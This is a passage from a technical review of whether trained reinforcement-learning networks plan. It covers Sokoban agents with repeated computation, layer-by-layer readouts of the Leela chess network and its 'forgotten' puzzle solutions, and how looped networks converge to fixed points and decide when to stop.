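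Deep networks can solve Boxoban puzzles without sharing weights between layers. An ordinary deep network in Guez's study solved 96 percent of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps, and one that Taufeeque's group trained for twice as long solved 97.9 percent. The poor result of the sixteen separate copies is therefore not good evidence that repetition achieves something depth cannot. Their design could in principle have represented a better policy, but they probably failed to learn it in the training they received. Sharing weights seems to make a deep policy easier to train, which is useful but has no particular connection to planning.

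One of the robot tasks does not require planning, although it appears to. In a puzzle of nine buttons, each press switches that button and its neighbors, and the robot must produce a given pattern. The order of the presses does not affect the final pattern, so a fixed rule can determine which buttons to press from how the current pattern differs from the target. The block applied once succeeded 89.9 percent of the time, and the Looped Actor succeeded 91.4 percent of the time.

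In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) investigated why policies with more iterations learn better. They repeated a small block, with gates like those of an LSTM, between one and ten times per action. On the hardest tasks, success increased up to tenfold between one and ten iterations, though it often peaked at five. The policies with different numbers of iterations again appear to be separate networks. One possible reason for the increase is that a better policy reaches more interesting situations and so collects better training data. Another is that a policy with more iterations can compute more from the same data.

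One experiment used pairs of agents to separate the effect of what the policy could compute from the effect of the data it collected. One agent acted, and the other learned only from the first agent's experience. When the acting agent used one iteration and the learner used five, the learner did far better, even though its data came from an agent that earned little reward. With the roles reversed, the one-iteration learner did worse than an ordinary one-iteration agent that collected its own data. Most of the benefit thus came from what the policy could compute. The kind of block also mattered. Repeating a residual block, a standard component without gates, did not bring the same improvement.

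The same group also measured when in an episode the additional computation is worth most. Suppose a policy with five iterations hands control to a policy with one iteration for *n* time steps and then takes over again. The loss is

*L*ₙ = *V*₅(*s*₀) − [ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ*V*₅(*s*ₙ) ]

Here *V*₅ is the value of a position under the five-iteration policy, and the rewards *r* are those that the one-iteration policy collects in the meantime. In a task where the agent carries four boxes to their targets, the loss grew with *n*. It was largest in the first half of the episode and close to zero near the end, when most boxes were in place. The hasty first pushes in Sokoban fit this pattern, since too little computation does the most harm in the early moves.

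### New levels, more boxes and larger boards

If repeated computation carries out a general procedure, the policy should also be able to solve problems that were not in its training data. Guez and colleagues tested this by training networks on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The success rate of DRC(3,3) was then 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while that of DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points lower. They also tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with seven, which reduced the success rate of DRC(3,3) by 3.5 percent and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5 percent.

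Networks that memorized levels would show the opposite pattern, with the larger one memorizing more and generalizing worse. But DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more weights and more modules than DRC(1,1), and does three times as much computation, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped.

Learning from little experience is an even less specific sign of planning. After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80 percent of unfiltered levels, while no other design in the comparison exceeded 25 percent. But on a simpler task, finding a path through a large grid with obstacles, a network built to imitate value iteration learned faster. It solved 80 percent of the grids after a million steps, compared with 30 percent for the DRC, although the DRC was slightly ahead after ten million. Learning speed seems to depend mostly on how well a design suits the task.

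Ghugare and colleagues trained their policies on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. In one test, the agent had learned to move boxes between neighboring quarters of a board and then had to move them between diagonally opposite quarters. The policy with repeated computation beat an ordinary shallow network on every test. It also beat a deep residual network on most of them, although that network had about five times as many weights and did about twice as much computation. Success on longer tasks is better evidence that a policy has learned a reusable procedure than a high score on new levels of familiar length, because a rule of thumb for short tasks may not work on longer ones.

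Taufeeque and colleagues ran the DRC on boards larger than the 10×10 size it was built for. Its final layers accept only one board size, but its repeated modules apply the same operation at every square and can run on a board of any size. They therefore kept the repeated modules' weights and replaced the final layers with small models that read the next action from the memory at each square and combined the results. They tested the modified network on a collection of levels made by people rather than by the Boxoban generator. It solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, 38 of 203 larger in one dimension, and 221 of 486 of the original size or smaller. The largest level it solved in each set within the collection had three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level.

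The network solved all the long but straightforward zigzag levels on square boards up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 on, however many thinking steps it got. This limit is hard to explain with any simple account of the repeated computation. More iterations should produce a longer plan if each one extends the plan by a few squares, or spread information further if they only spread information about the board. Something else must fail at that size, perhaps the memory's ability to keep a long route intact, or the small models that replaced the final layers.

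Explicit search has no comparable limit as long as it has enough time and memory. On the hard Boxoban levels, Guez's group compared DRC(9,1) with a tree search that used the weaker DRC(1,1) to suggest moves. DRC(9,1) solved 80 percent of the levels in less than 48 minutes of evaluation, while the tree search solved 94 percent in ten hours.

### Gains without planning, and planning without gains

Theoretical results give a general reason to expect gains from more computation. Ghugare and colleagues describe policies as idealized computer programs with limits on their length and number of steps. Let *t*(*n*) be a number of steps for an input of *n* bits, and *g*(*n*) a limit that grows more slowly than *t*(*n*)/log *t*(*n*). They prove that in some tasks the best policy needs a number of steps proportional to *t*(*n*), and every policy limited to *g*(*n*) steps earns arbitrarily less reward.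 They also prove that a limited policy can match the best one on all training tasks and still do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones.

These results prove that such tasks exist, but they don't establish that Sokoban is one of them or that training will find the better policy. The additional computation also doesn't have to be planning. Rusch and colleagues prove a related theorem for tasks in which each episode has a single action. In these tasks, a policy that always spends the same amount of time on inputs of a given length needs more than *n*² steps to earn the maximum reward. There are no later actions to consider, so the computation cannot be working out a sequence of moves. It only has to answer a difficult question about the present input, and on the skeptical reading, the DRC's extra iterations do the same.

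More computation can also lead to worse outcomes. Chen (2026) found this in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, with a planner that has an explicit world model. In a simulated task called PushT, the planner has to push a block into a given position. It starts with a sequence of commands, predicts where they lead, and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the distance between the predicted result and the goal. It then executes the sequence with the smallest predicted distance among those it has scored, so scoring further updates cannot make the predicted result worse.

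Chen tested eight scenes, each with two versions of the world model, for a total of 16 cases. In each case, Chen replayed the same ten opening commands and then varied the number of updates for the next decision only. Every later decision used eight updates. The planner succeeded in nine cases with four updates, eight cases with eight, and seven cases with twelve. All the differences came from one scene. With one version of the world model, four updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the attempt succeeded. Eight or twelve updates improved the plan by the planner's own measure, lowering the predicted cost to 10.3, but the attempt failed.

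A single scene is not enough to tell how often this happens or why. The possible causes Chen lists include an inaccurate world model, an unsuitable measure of distance and the influence of later decisions. Still, the planner, like the Dyna agents that never used the shortcut, did not benefit from planning more. If more computation doesn't improve the results of a network like the DRC, that is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't planning.

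The gain from thinking steps is still the best behavioral evidence about the DRC, because the weights and levels stay the same and only the thinking time changes. The gain rules out a network that only looks up stored moves, but the DRC could still be using the extra time only to fill its memory or work out which squares connect. The success rate records only whether the agent finished the level, up to 120 time steps after the thinking steps, so it cannot show which decision the extra thinking changed.

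## Whether the choice of action is revised along the way

More iterations can help a policy by reversing a bad decision. They can also raise the probability of the action it already prefers, which helps if the policy samples its actions from the probabilities. To distinguish these cases, researchers take the network's internal state after an early iteration and pass it through the layers that normally produce the action probabilities. This *readout* gives the action preferences that the network would have had if it had stopped at that point. A *revision* is a change of the preferred action between two readouts while the observation stays the same.

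The most detailed results come from a chess network with no repeated layers, so its readouts are taken at successive layers instead of successive iterations. The same measures apply to both.

### Measures of revision

The simplest measure of revision is the share of positions where the most probable action in the readout changes from one iteration to the next. Near-ties inflate this number. If "left" drops from 50.1 to 49.9 percent and "down" takes the lead, that counts as a revision even though the probabilities have barely changed.

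Kendall's τ compares complete rankings. It takes every pair of actions and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Sokoban has four actions and therefore six pairs to compare. Suppose the final ranking is left, down, up, right. An earlier ranking of down, left, up, right gives τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, although its top action is different. An earlier ranking of left, right, up, down has the same top action but gives τ = 0. Detecting a change in the preferred action therefore requires comparing the top actions directly.

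Entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ(*a*) log *p*ₖ(*a*), measures how evenly probability is spread over the actions. If a network ranks the actions early and then only becomes more certain, τ is high from the start and entropy falls. If the ranking changes while entropy stays about the same, the network is reordering the actions without becoming more certain.

None of these measures distinguishes good revisions from bad ones. To do that, researchers need to know the correct action in each position, for example from a solver. They can then count the positions where the chosen action changes from wrong to right, *n*₊, and those where it changes from right to wrong, *n*₋. The net improvement over *n* positions is (*n*₊ − *n*₋)/*n*. The table shows two invented policies on 1,000 positions, with one readout after the second iteration and one at the end.

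| Second iteration → end | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong → right | 20 | 170 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong → the same wrong action | 370 | 140 |
| Wrong → a different wrong action | 10 | 90 |

Both policies improve from 600 correct positions to 620, a gain of two percentage points, so a success curve like those in the previous section would look the same for both. Policy A changes its action in 30 positions and never for the worse. Policy B changes its action in 410 and spoils almost as many decisions as it corrects. Policy B would be right in 770 positions if someone could stop it at the better of the two readouts each time.

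### A chess network read layer by layer

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with about 95 million weights and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and it represents each of the 64 squares as a token. The *policy head* turns the last layer's output into move probabilities, and the *value head* turns it into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

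In simplified form, each layer computes something new from the current state *h*, adds it to a scaled copy of *h*, and normalizes the sum:

*h* ← Norm( α*h* + *F*(*h*) )

To get a readout after layer 6, the researchers set *F* to zero in all later layers, keep the normalization, and apply the policy head as usual. This is their version of the logit lens, and it adds no trained parts.

The researchers first checked whether the readouts could play chess. In a tournament, every readout played 400 games against every other, always choosing its most probable move. Strength was measured in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent. The readout from the input, before any layer had run, reached 351. Ratings rose to 993 after layer 5 and only slightly more, to 1082, after layer 10. They then rose steeply, to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the output. When the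 researchers entered the readouts as players on the chess site Lichess, the ratings again rose most in the last layers.

The ranking of moves approached its final form abruptly. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the median τ between each readout and the output stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply, while the median entropy changed little. The result was nearly the same when the researchers considered only moves that were among the top five after at least one layer, so reshuffling among low-ranked moves doesn't explain it. In most positions the network kept reordering the moves until late, but in a minority the ranking settled early.

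In one puzzle, for example, Black can sacrifice the knight on g3 with check, and after a pawn takes it, the rook gives mate on h6.

| Readout after | Most probable move | Probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24 |
| Layer 0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23 |
| Layer 1 | Rook takes on e5 | 21 |
| Layer 2 | Queen takes on b2 | 24 |
| Layer 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26 |
| Layer 4 | Queen takes on b2 | 28 |
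| Layer 5 | Rook takes on e5 | 24 |
| Layers 6 to 8 | **Knight to g3, check** | 20 to 27 |
| Layers 9 and 10 | Queen to g1, check | 47 to 49 |
| Layer 11 | **Knight to g3, check** | 39 |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52 |
| Layer 13 | **Knight to g3, check** | 49 |
| Output | **Knight to g3, check** | 88 |

The top move changes eleven times in fifteen steps. It goes from wrong to right three times and from right to wrong twice, but comparing the input with the output would show only one improvement.

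### Forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, the network ranks the correct first move highest after an intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles *forgotten* and searched for them among about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. To exclude obvious answers, they kept only puzzles in which a weaker network gave the solution's first move a probability below 5 percent. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Under the same basic filters, the network's output was correct in 23,601 puzzles.

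The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

In forgotten puzzles, both the policy head and the value head miss the win when the network chooses its move. The value head gives the puzzle position an average win probability of only 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average rises to 75.6 percent, and in 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one. But this comparison takes two further runs of the network, each on a board where the move has already been made, so it doesn't show that the network rates the correct move higher while picking another.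 It shows that trying out both moves and evaluating the results would usually have exposed the mistake.

In one of these puzzles, a queen sacrifice forces mate on the next move. The sacrifice has a probability of 57 percent after layer 13, but only 35.99 percent at the output, where a pawn move has 36.12 percent. The value head estimates the chance of winning at 8.3 percent in the puzzle position, 99.3 percent after the sacrifice, and 0.2 percent after the pawn move.

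The same puzzle shows a weakness in the definition. The queen sacrifice already ranked first after layer 0, with 63 percent probability, probably because it captures a piece and gives check. Early layers favor captures, and most solutions to forgotten puzzles contain captures and checks. A correct move has to rank first in only one of about fifteen readouts, so some of the 8,648 puzzles may count as forgotten only because an early layer happened to favor the right move. This clearly doesn't explain many of the others. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and in 63.4 percent of the puzzles the solution still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and loses the lead only in the final feed-forward step.

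### Learned preferences for safe play

To find out what displaces the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each readout favors. They took 10,000 ordinary positions and used hand-written evaluation terms from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king or the opponent's threats. If *c*(*s*) is the value of one such term in position *s*, the preference of the readout after layer *l* is

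Δ*c*ₗ = Σₘ *p*ₗ(*m*) · [ *c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*) ]

where *m* runs over the legal moves and *s*ₘ is the position after move *m*. Early and middle readouts favor moves that threaten the opponent and expose the opposing king. Late ones increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then calculated how the internal state would have to change for the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the state in that direction after layer 13. They chose the strength of the shift on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, then applied the shift to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that appeared in both sets. With the shift, the network solved 71.7 percent of the remaining forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less on the general set.

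On the general set, the shift solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that had been solved without it, which raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 percent of those that no readout had solved. So the shift does more than uncover hidden solutions. It also makes the network play more aggressively, and this helps on puzzles because their authors or selection rules favor positions where a sharp move wins. The higher rate among forgotten puzzles still supports the explanation, since those are the puzzles where, if the explanation is right, caution displaced a move that was already in the lead.

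Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a different Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced the error to the network putting too much weight on defensive considerations around one of White's pawns. One position is weak support, though it comes from a different network and a different method.

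Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether a fault in the training objective could explain the missed sacrifices. The policy head learns to match the results of Leela's tree search, so if the search also missed these moves, the network would only be doing what it had learned. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the network towards the solution.

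The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo points, so late layers are not harmful in general, and caution is presumably right in most games. The harmful changes are rare but account for a large share of the failures. The percentages for the general set imply that roughly 450 of its 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, or about 40 percent of those the network failed.

### From internal computation to behavior

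Jenner and colleagues had already found signs of look-ahead in this network (a later section describes this work). Sandmann and colleagues repeated their tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs, with somewhat weaker effects. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a network will play the move its look-ahead points to, or that a wrong move means look-ahead was absent.

The evidence is less complete for the stronger claim that look-ahead had solved these puzzles before something else overrode the solution. The researchers tested 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They cut a single attention connection that carries information from the square of the solver's second move back to the square of the first. The correct move then lost first place in 29.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when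 they instead cut all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head. Cutting a second connection of the same kind as well raised the figure to 44.4 percent. These figures are lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. But for more than half of these puzzles, there is no direct evidence that the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, and a preference for captures and checks could have produced it.

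This also complicates the definitions of planning described earlier. Bush and colleagues require that plans influence the choice of action. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the connection lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Look-ahead influenced the probabilities but not enough to determine the move, so applying this definition means deciding how much influence is enough. Taufeeque and colleagues require that a decoded plan predict later actions accurately on average. A network could meet that requirement and still depart from its plan in a few unusual positions. In Leela, such departures cluster around sacrifices, so an average over ordinary positions would hide them.

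### Revision without planning, and planning without revision

Networks also revise their answers in tasks that involve no actions. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added classifiers to the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks. For half of the images that the networks misclassified, an earlier layer had given the right answer. The researchers call this the destructive effect of "overthinking". Classifying an image doesn't involve considering future states, so a network can revise its answer, even for the worse, without planning.

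The revisions in the knight puzzle could also come from a network that applies increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb, one after another, without predicting what any move leads to. Before squares have exchanged any information, the network favors queen moves. It then favors captures, later a queen check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the sacrifice. Randomness can cause revisions as well. The robot policy of Tur and colleagues starts from random noise, so it may favor different actions in two runs on the same observation. To isolate the effect of computation, researchers would have to repeat the run with different noise and subtract the changes due to noise.

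A planner may never revise its choice of action. In the two-box level shown earlier, value iteration switches from the greedy push to the walk on the thirteenth sweep. Four moves later, the agent is to the left of the lower box. Pushing the box to the right earns an immediate reward and is also the correct move, so it ranks first from the first sweep onwards. The bonus for finishing reaches this position on the ninth sweep and changes only the size of the estimate. The procedure is the same in both positions, but its initial choice needs correcting only in the first.

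More frequent revision is therefore only weak evidence that a network plans. The test becomes more informative if researchers compare positions where the obvious action fails because of something several moves ahead with positions that are hard for other reasons. If the network predicts consequences, it should change from a wrong action to a right one more often in the first group, though better features could still explain part of the difference.

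### What a readout measures

All of this assumes that a readout reveals a preference. Leela's policy head learned to interpret only the state after the last layer. A state from the middle of the network may contain the solution in a form that the policy head cannot use, and the readout will then make the computation look worse than it is. This may partly explain the plateau between layers 5 and 10, where the readouts hardly improve even though look-ahead information about the solver's next move already affects the output from those middle layers onwards.

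A readout can also present one kind of information as another. In the knight puzzle, the rook move that leads after layer 12 is the solution's mating move, played one move too early. Sandmann and colleagues describe it as a positional move, but the state may instead have contained the rook's future move, and the policy head may have scored it as a candidate for the present one. If so, the "revision" at layer 12 was not a change of preference.

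There is also good evidence that the readouts are meaningful, since they get stronger with depth and play recognizable chess. The method requires choosing how to handle certain constants in the normalization steps, but the alternative choice changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and leaves the set of forgotten puzzles almost the same. Training a separate decoder for each layer would deal with the difference in format. But the usual decoders of this kind are trained to reproduce the final output, which penalizes the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle.

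Leela's layers do not share weights, so a change between two layers may occur because they do different jobs. The last layer may apply a general correction towards safe play to whatever it receives. A policy that repeats one block uses the same weights in every round, so a shift towards safety that appeared only late would have to come from something in the state. The layers after the block run only once, so they could still make this kind of correction. We can therefore conclude from forgotten puzzles that such overrides occur in deep networks, but not how common they are in looped ones.

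Readouts are easier to justify in a looped policy, although this depends on which states the output layers were trained on. The Looped Actor may stop after any loop from the second to the sixteenth, so its output layers were trained on states from different loops. A readout after the sixth loop is the decision it would make if it stopped there. The DRC always completes its iterations, usually three, before it acts, and its output layers were never trained on the states in between. Researchers can still take a reliable readout after each thinking step, because the DRC normally produces an action at that point.

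### Revisions in looped policies

The Looped Actor computes new action probabilities in each loop, because its stopping rule compares the probabilities from successive loops, so revisions could be measured. Rusch and colleagues do not report how often the preferred action changes between loops, or how many changes go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They do report how many loops the policy uses and how well a probe can decode future pushes after each loop, which later sections discuss. The published results do not establish whether later loops reverse the policy's decisions or only make it more certain of them.

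The hasty first pushes described in the previous section are indirect evidence that the DRC revises its choice of action. On the levels that it solves only with six thinking steps, the extra iterations must have changed some of its decisions. But the comparison by Taufeeque and colleagues includes only levels where the extra time helped, so it leaves out every decision that the extra time made worse.

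A complete count would take little more work. Boxoban levels are small enough for a solver to determine, for each position, which actions keep the level solvable. Researchers could record the DRC's preferred action after every thinking step, or the Looped Actor's after every loop, and sort the changes as in the table of invented policies. They would have to treat every action that keeps the level solvable as correct, because several routes are often equally good and switching between them is neither a gain nor a loss.

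## Whether the computation settles, and when it stops

A policy that revises its decision has to stop at some point and act. If its preferences have settled by then, more time wouldn't change the action; otherwise, the action depends on when the computation stops. Very simple processes also settle, and some networks settle because their designers built them to, so settling doesn't show that a policy has finished deliberating.

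### State, probabilities and action

Let *z*ᵢ be the network's internal state after iteration *i*, *f* the operation it repeats, and *x* the encoded observation. A *fixed point* is a state that *f* leaves unchanged. Researchers measure how far a state is from being one by its residual, the change that one more iteration would make. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, divide this change by the size of the new state:

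*r*ᵢ = ‖*f*(*z*ᵢ; *x*) − *z*ᵢ‖ / ( ‖*f*(*z*ᵢ; *x*)‖ + ε )

The bars stand for the largest absolute entry, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A residual of 0.1 means the largest change is a tenth the size of the largest entry of the new state.

The action probabilities can also settle. The usual measure of their change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between successive iterations:

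*D*ᵢ = Σₐ *p*ᵢ₋₁(*a*) log [ *p*ᵢ₋₁(*a*) / *p*ᵢ(*a*) ]

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Finally, the chosen action has settled if the same action stays the most probable in every later iteration.

These three kinds of convergence don't always occur together. The state may keep changing in ways that don't affect the action probabilities, so the residual stays high while the probabilities stay constant. The probability of the leading action may rise from 60 to 90 percent without changing the choice. The choice can also change when the divergence is tiny. With two actions, a fall from 51 to 49 percent in the leading action's probability reverses the choice, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

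Slow drift is harder to detect. A policy that moves two percentage points per iteration has a divergence of about 0.0008 each time, so it would pass a convergence test with a threshold of 0.001 after any iteration. Ten iterations later, an action's probability could have risen from 40 to 60 percent. A small change between two iterations is good evidence of convergence only if something ensures that later changes will be smaller.

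### Value iteration, where settling is guaranteed

Value iteration has such a guarantee. Let *TV* be the table that one sweep, called a Bellman update, produces from a table *V*. The sweep scores each action as the immediate reward plus γ times the next position's value in *V*, then gives each position the score of its best action.

Suppose two tables differ by at most *d* in any position. After one sweep, the score of each action differs by at most γ*d*, because the rewards are the same and the discount factor shrinks the rest. The best scores then also differ by at most γ*d*. Every sweep therefore brings any two tables closer together:

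‖*TV* − *TU*‖ ≤ γ‖*V* − *U*‖

An operation with this property for some factor below 1 is called a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, here the table *V*\* of correct values, and repeating it from any starting table approaches that point. After *k* sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. If the last change had size δ, the remaining error is at most γδ/(1 − γ).

A problem with three states shows how slowly the guarantee can take effect. In state A, the agent can take a reward of 2, which ends the episode, or walk to B for no reward. From B it walks to C, again for no reward. In C it earns a reward of 1 at every time step, forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at zero.

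| Sweep | Value of C | Value of B | Taking the reward in A | Walking on from A | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Take |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Take |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 0.81 | Take |
| 4 | 3.44 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.54 | Take |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.10 | 2.00 | 2.20 | Walk |
| 44 | 9.90 | 8.90 | 2.00 | 8.00 | Walk |
| Limit | 10.00 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 8.10 | Walk |

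The action ranked best in A and its value do not change for four sweeps, so a stopping rule based only on state A would stop after the second sweep, with the wrong action. Checking the whole table would show that the values are still changing, by as much as 0.73 in the fourth sweep, when the formula's error bound is 6.6. The action is correct from the fifth sweep on, but the values take 44 sweeps to come within 0.1 of their limits.

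### Settling without planning, and planning without settling

Many contractions have nothing to do with planning. Let *x* be the immediate reward for taking minus the immediate reward for walking, which is 2 in state A. A policy repeats

*z* ← ½*z* + *x*

and takes the reward if *z* ends up positive. If it starts at −6, it goes through −1, 1.5, 2.75 and 3.375 towards its fixed point at 4. It converges from any start, and faster than value iteration. It even revises its choice at the second step, from the correct action to the wrong one. But it never considers what lies beyond A.

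Convergence is not sufficient for planning, and it isn't necessary either, because a planner may act before its computation settles. Suppose a tree search from A has time to look only four moves ahead. It finds rewards worth 1.54 for walking, so it chooses to take 2 instead. With a fifth move, it would have found 2.20 and chosen to walk. The search stopped too early, but it still planned, because it predicted the consequences of both options and compared them.

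Settling is useful in value iteration because, if the model is right, the fixed point contains the correct value of every position. A trained network may also have a fixed point, but there is no theorem about what that point represents.

### Networks built to reach a fixed point

Movahedi and colleagues designed a looped transformer that stops when its state stops changing. It has seven million weights and solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Before each loop, the network multiplies the old state by a learned factor α₂ below 1 and mixes the encoded puzzle back in. This scaling and similar scaling inside the block keep the state from growing without limit.

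A bounded state can still keep changing forever, so convergence needs a stronger condition. Let λ be the largest factor by which the block can magnify the difference between two states. If α₂λ is below 1, each loop is a contraction, and the residual after *i* loops is at most (α₂λ)ⁱ times the initial one. Shrinking the residual to a tenth takes at most 4 loops if α₂λ is 0.5 and 22 if it is 0.9. A small α₂λ makes the network settle quickly, but Movahedi's group notes that too strong a contraction severely limits what the network can compute. They therefore let training adjust the scaling, so α₂λ may not stay below 1.

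For some inputs, the state did keep moving around in a small region without converging. Suppose that, near a fixed point, every loop multiplies the deviation by −1.2. The state then jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other and gets further away each time. The remedy is to move only part of the way:

*z* ← η *f*(*z*; *x*) + (1 − η) *z*

With η = 0.5, the multiplier becomes 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1, and the state converges within a few loops. The fixed points do not change. The program lowers η whenever the residual has not improved for several loops, and stops when the residual is small enough or η is too small. Some runs can therefore stop without reaching a fixed point.

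The network solved 94.2 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudokus, and used more loops on puzzles with more empty cells. But a low residual did not indicate how good the answers were. Two versions of the network that normalize their states differently had similar residuals, both below the stopping threshold, yet one kept improving for almost twice as much computation as the other.

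Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, address this gap between settling and being right. They use the word *attractor* for a fixed point, or a small set of states, that draws in the states around it. A network can have an attractor that corresponds to the correct solution and others that correspond to wrong ones. To find out which it reaches, they started networks from 512 random states on each of 256 Sudokus. They distinguish four situations:

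- No attractor gives the correct answer, so neither more iterations nor new starts help.
- Correct and wrong attractors exist side by side, and the starting state decides which one the network reaches. New starts help most here.
- The correct attractor exists but draws in few states, so it takes both new starts and more iterations to reach it reliably.
- The correct attractor draws in almost everything, and more iterations reliably improve the answer.

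They also work out when a small residual guarantees a correct answer. Suppose the state is near an attractor where each iteration shrinks differences by at least a factor *L* < 1. Let *m* be the smallest lead that a correct symbol has over its competitors at the attractor, and let *G* be the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the state. The answer is correct if

residual < (1 − *L*) *m* / *G*

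With *L* = 0.9, *m* = 2 and *G* = 4, for example, the residual has to be below 0.05. The formula assumes that the attractor gives the correct answer, which is what a user would like to know. Near a wrong attractor, a small residual only means that the network has settled on a wrong answer.

Their experiments confirm that a small residual does not guarantee a correct answer. They ran networks from several random starts and took the answer from the run with the smallest residual. For an earlier design, this could be worse than a majority vote among the runs, since some runs converged firmly on wrong answers. Training with random starting states and a little noise in every iteration made the smallest residual a reliable guide to the correct answer, and choosing by it often beat the vote.

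### Path independence and overthinking

If a network reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, its answer depends only on the problem. Anil and colleagues introduced this property as *path independence* in 2022. According to Huang and colleagues, Anil's group argued that further iterations can then reliably refine an answer because they have a well-defined state to approach. Value iteration is path-independent, but so is the rule *z* ← ½*z* + *x*, which only doubles *x*.

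Huang's group relaxes the requirement of a single fixed point and requires only that most runs end near states that give the correct solution. Training from random starting states encourages this, because the network has to give the same answer from all of them. On mazes with a unique solution, random starting states raised accuracy from 44.9 to 68.6 percent, and adding noise raised it to 82.2 percent. On Sudoku, the two changes together raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

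Running a network for longer than in training can also make it lose a correct answer. Kaya and colleagues called this "overthinking" in image classifiers, and Bansal and colleagues studied it in 2022 in networks that repeat one block. According to Movahedi and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues' experiments showed that such a network can become a contraction near its solution during training. If it does, further iterations pull the state back towards the solution, so the network keeps its correct answer.

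Newer networks can keep improving well past the number of iterations used in training. Huang's group trained with at most 16 iterations and tested with up to 1,024. On Sudoku-Lite puzzles, accuracy rose from 84.3 percent at 16 iterations to 90.9 at 64 and 96.1 at 1,024. With 64 iterations and 128 random starts per puzzle, the group reached 99.8 percent on Sudoku-Extreme. Overthinking is therefore avoidable, at least on puzzles that have one solution and a fixed size. However, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, Knutson and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks of this kind generalize poorly and don't implement correct algorithms.

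The DRC has no built-in tendency to settle. Taufeeque's group ran the version with replaced final layers on levels made by people. It solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed 128 thinking steps (384 iterations) to solve another. Whatever guides the DRC's actions must still have been changing after dozens of iterations, for the worse on the first level and for the better on the second.

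Path independence would be a useful test for the DRC because the network carries its state from one time step to the next. Researchers could bring the agent to the same board by different routes, give it thinking steps, and compare its action preferences. If the preferences still differed after many thinking steps, the agent would be relying on its history as well as on the board. It could still be planning, since a planner may reasonably keep an earlier plan.

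### How the Looped Actor decides to stop

The Looped Actor is based on Movahedi's network but uses a different stopping rule. Rusch and colleagues compare action probabilities rather than states, and stop the computation at the first loop where the KL divergence from the previous loop is below 0.001. The rule adds no weights to the network, and training doesn't adjust it.

Other looped networks use a learned stopping rule. Huang's group, for example, trained an additional output to predict whether the current answer is correct. On Sudoku-Lite, this rule cut the average number of iterations from 1,024 to 59 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training the additional output requires known solutions, but reinforcement learning supplies only rewards. A rule that uses just the network's own probabilities is therefore more practical for a policy.

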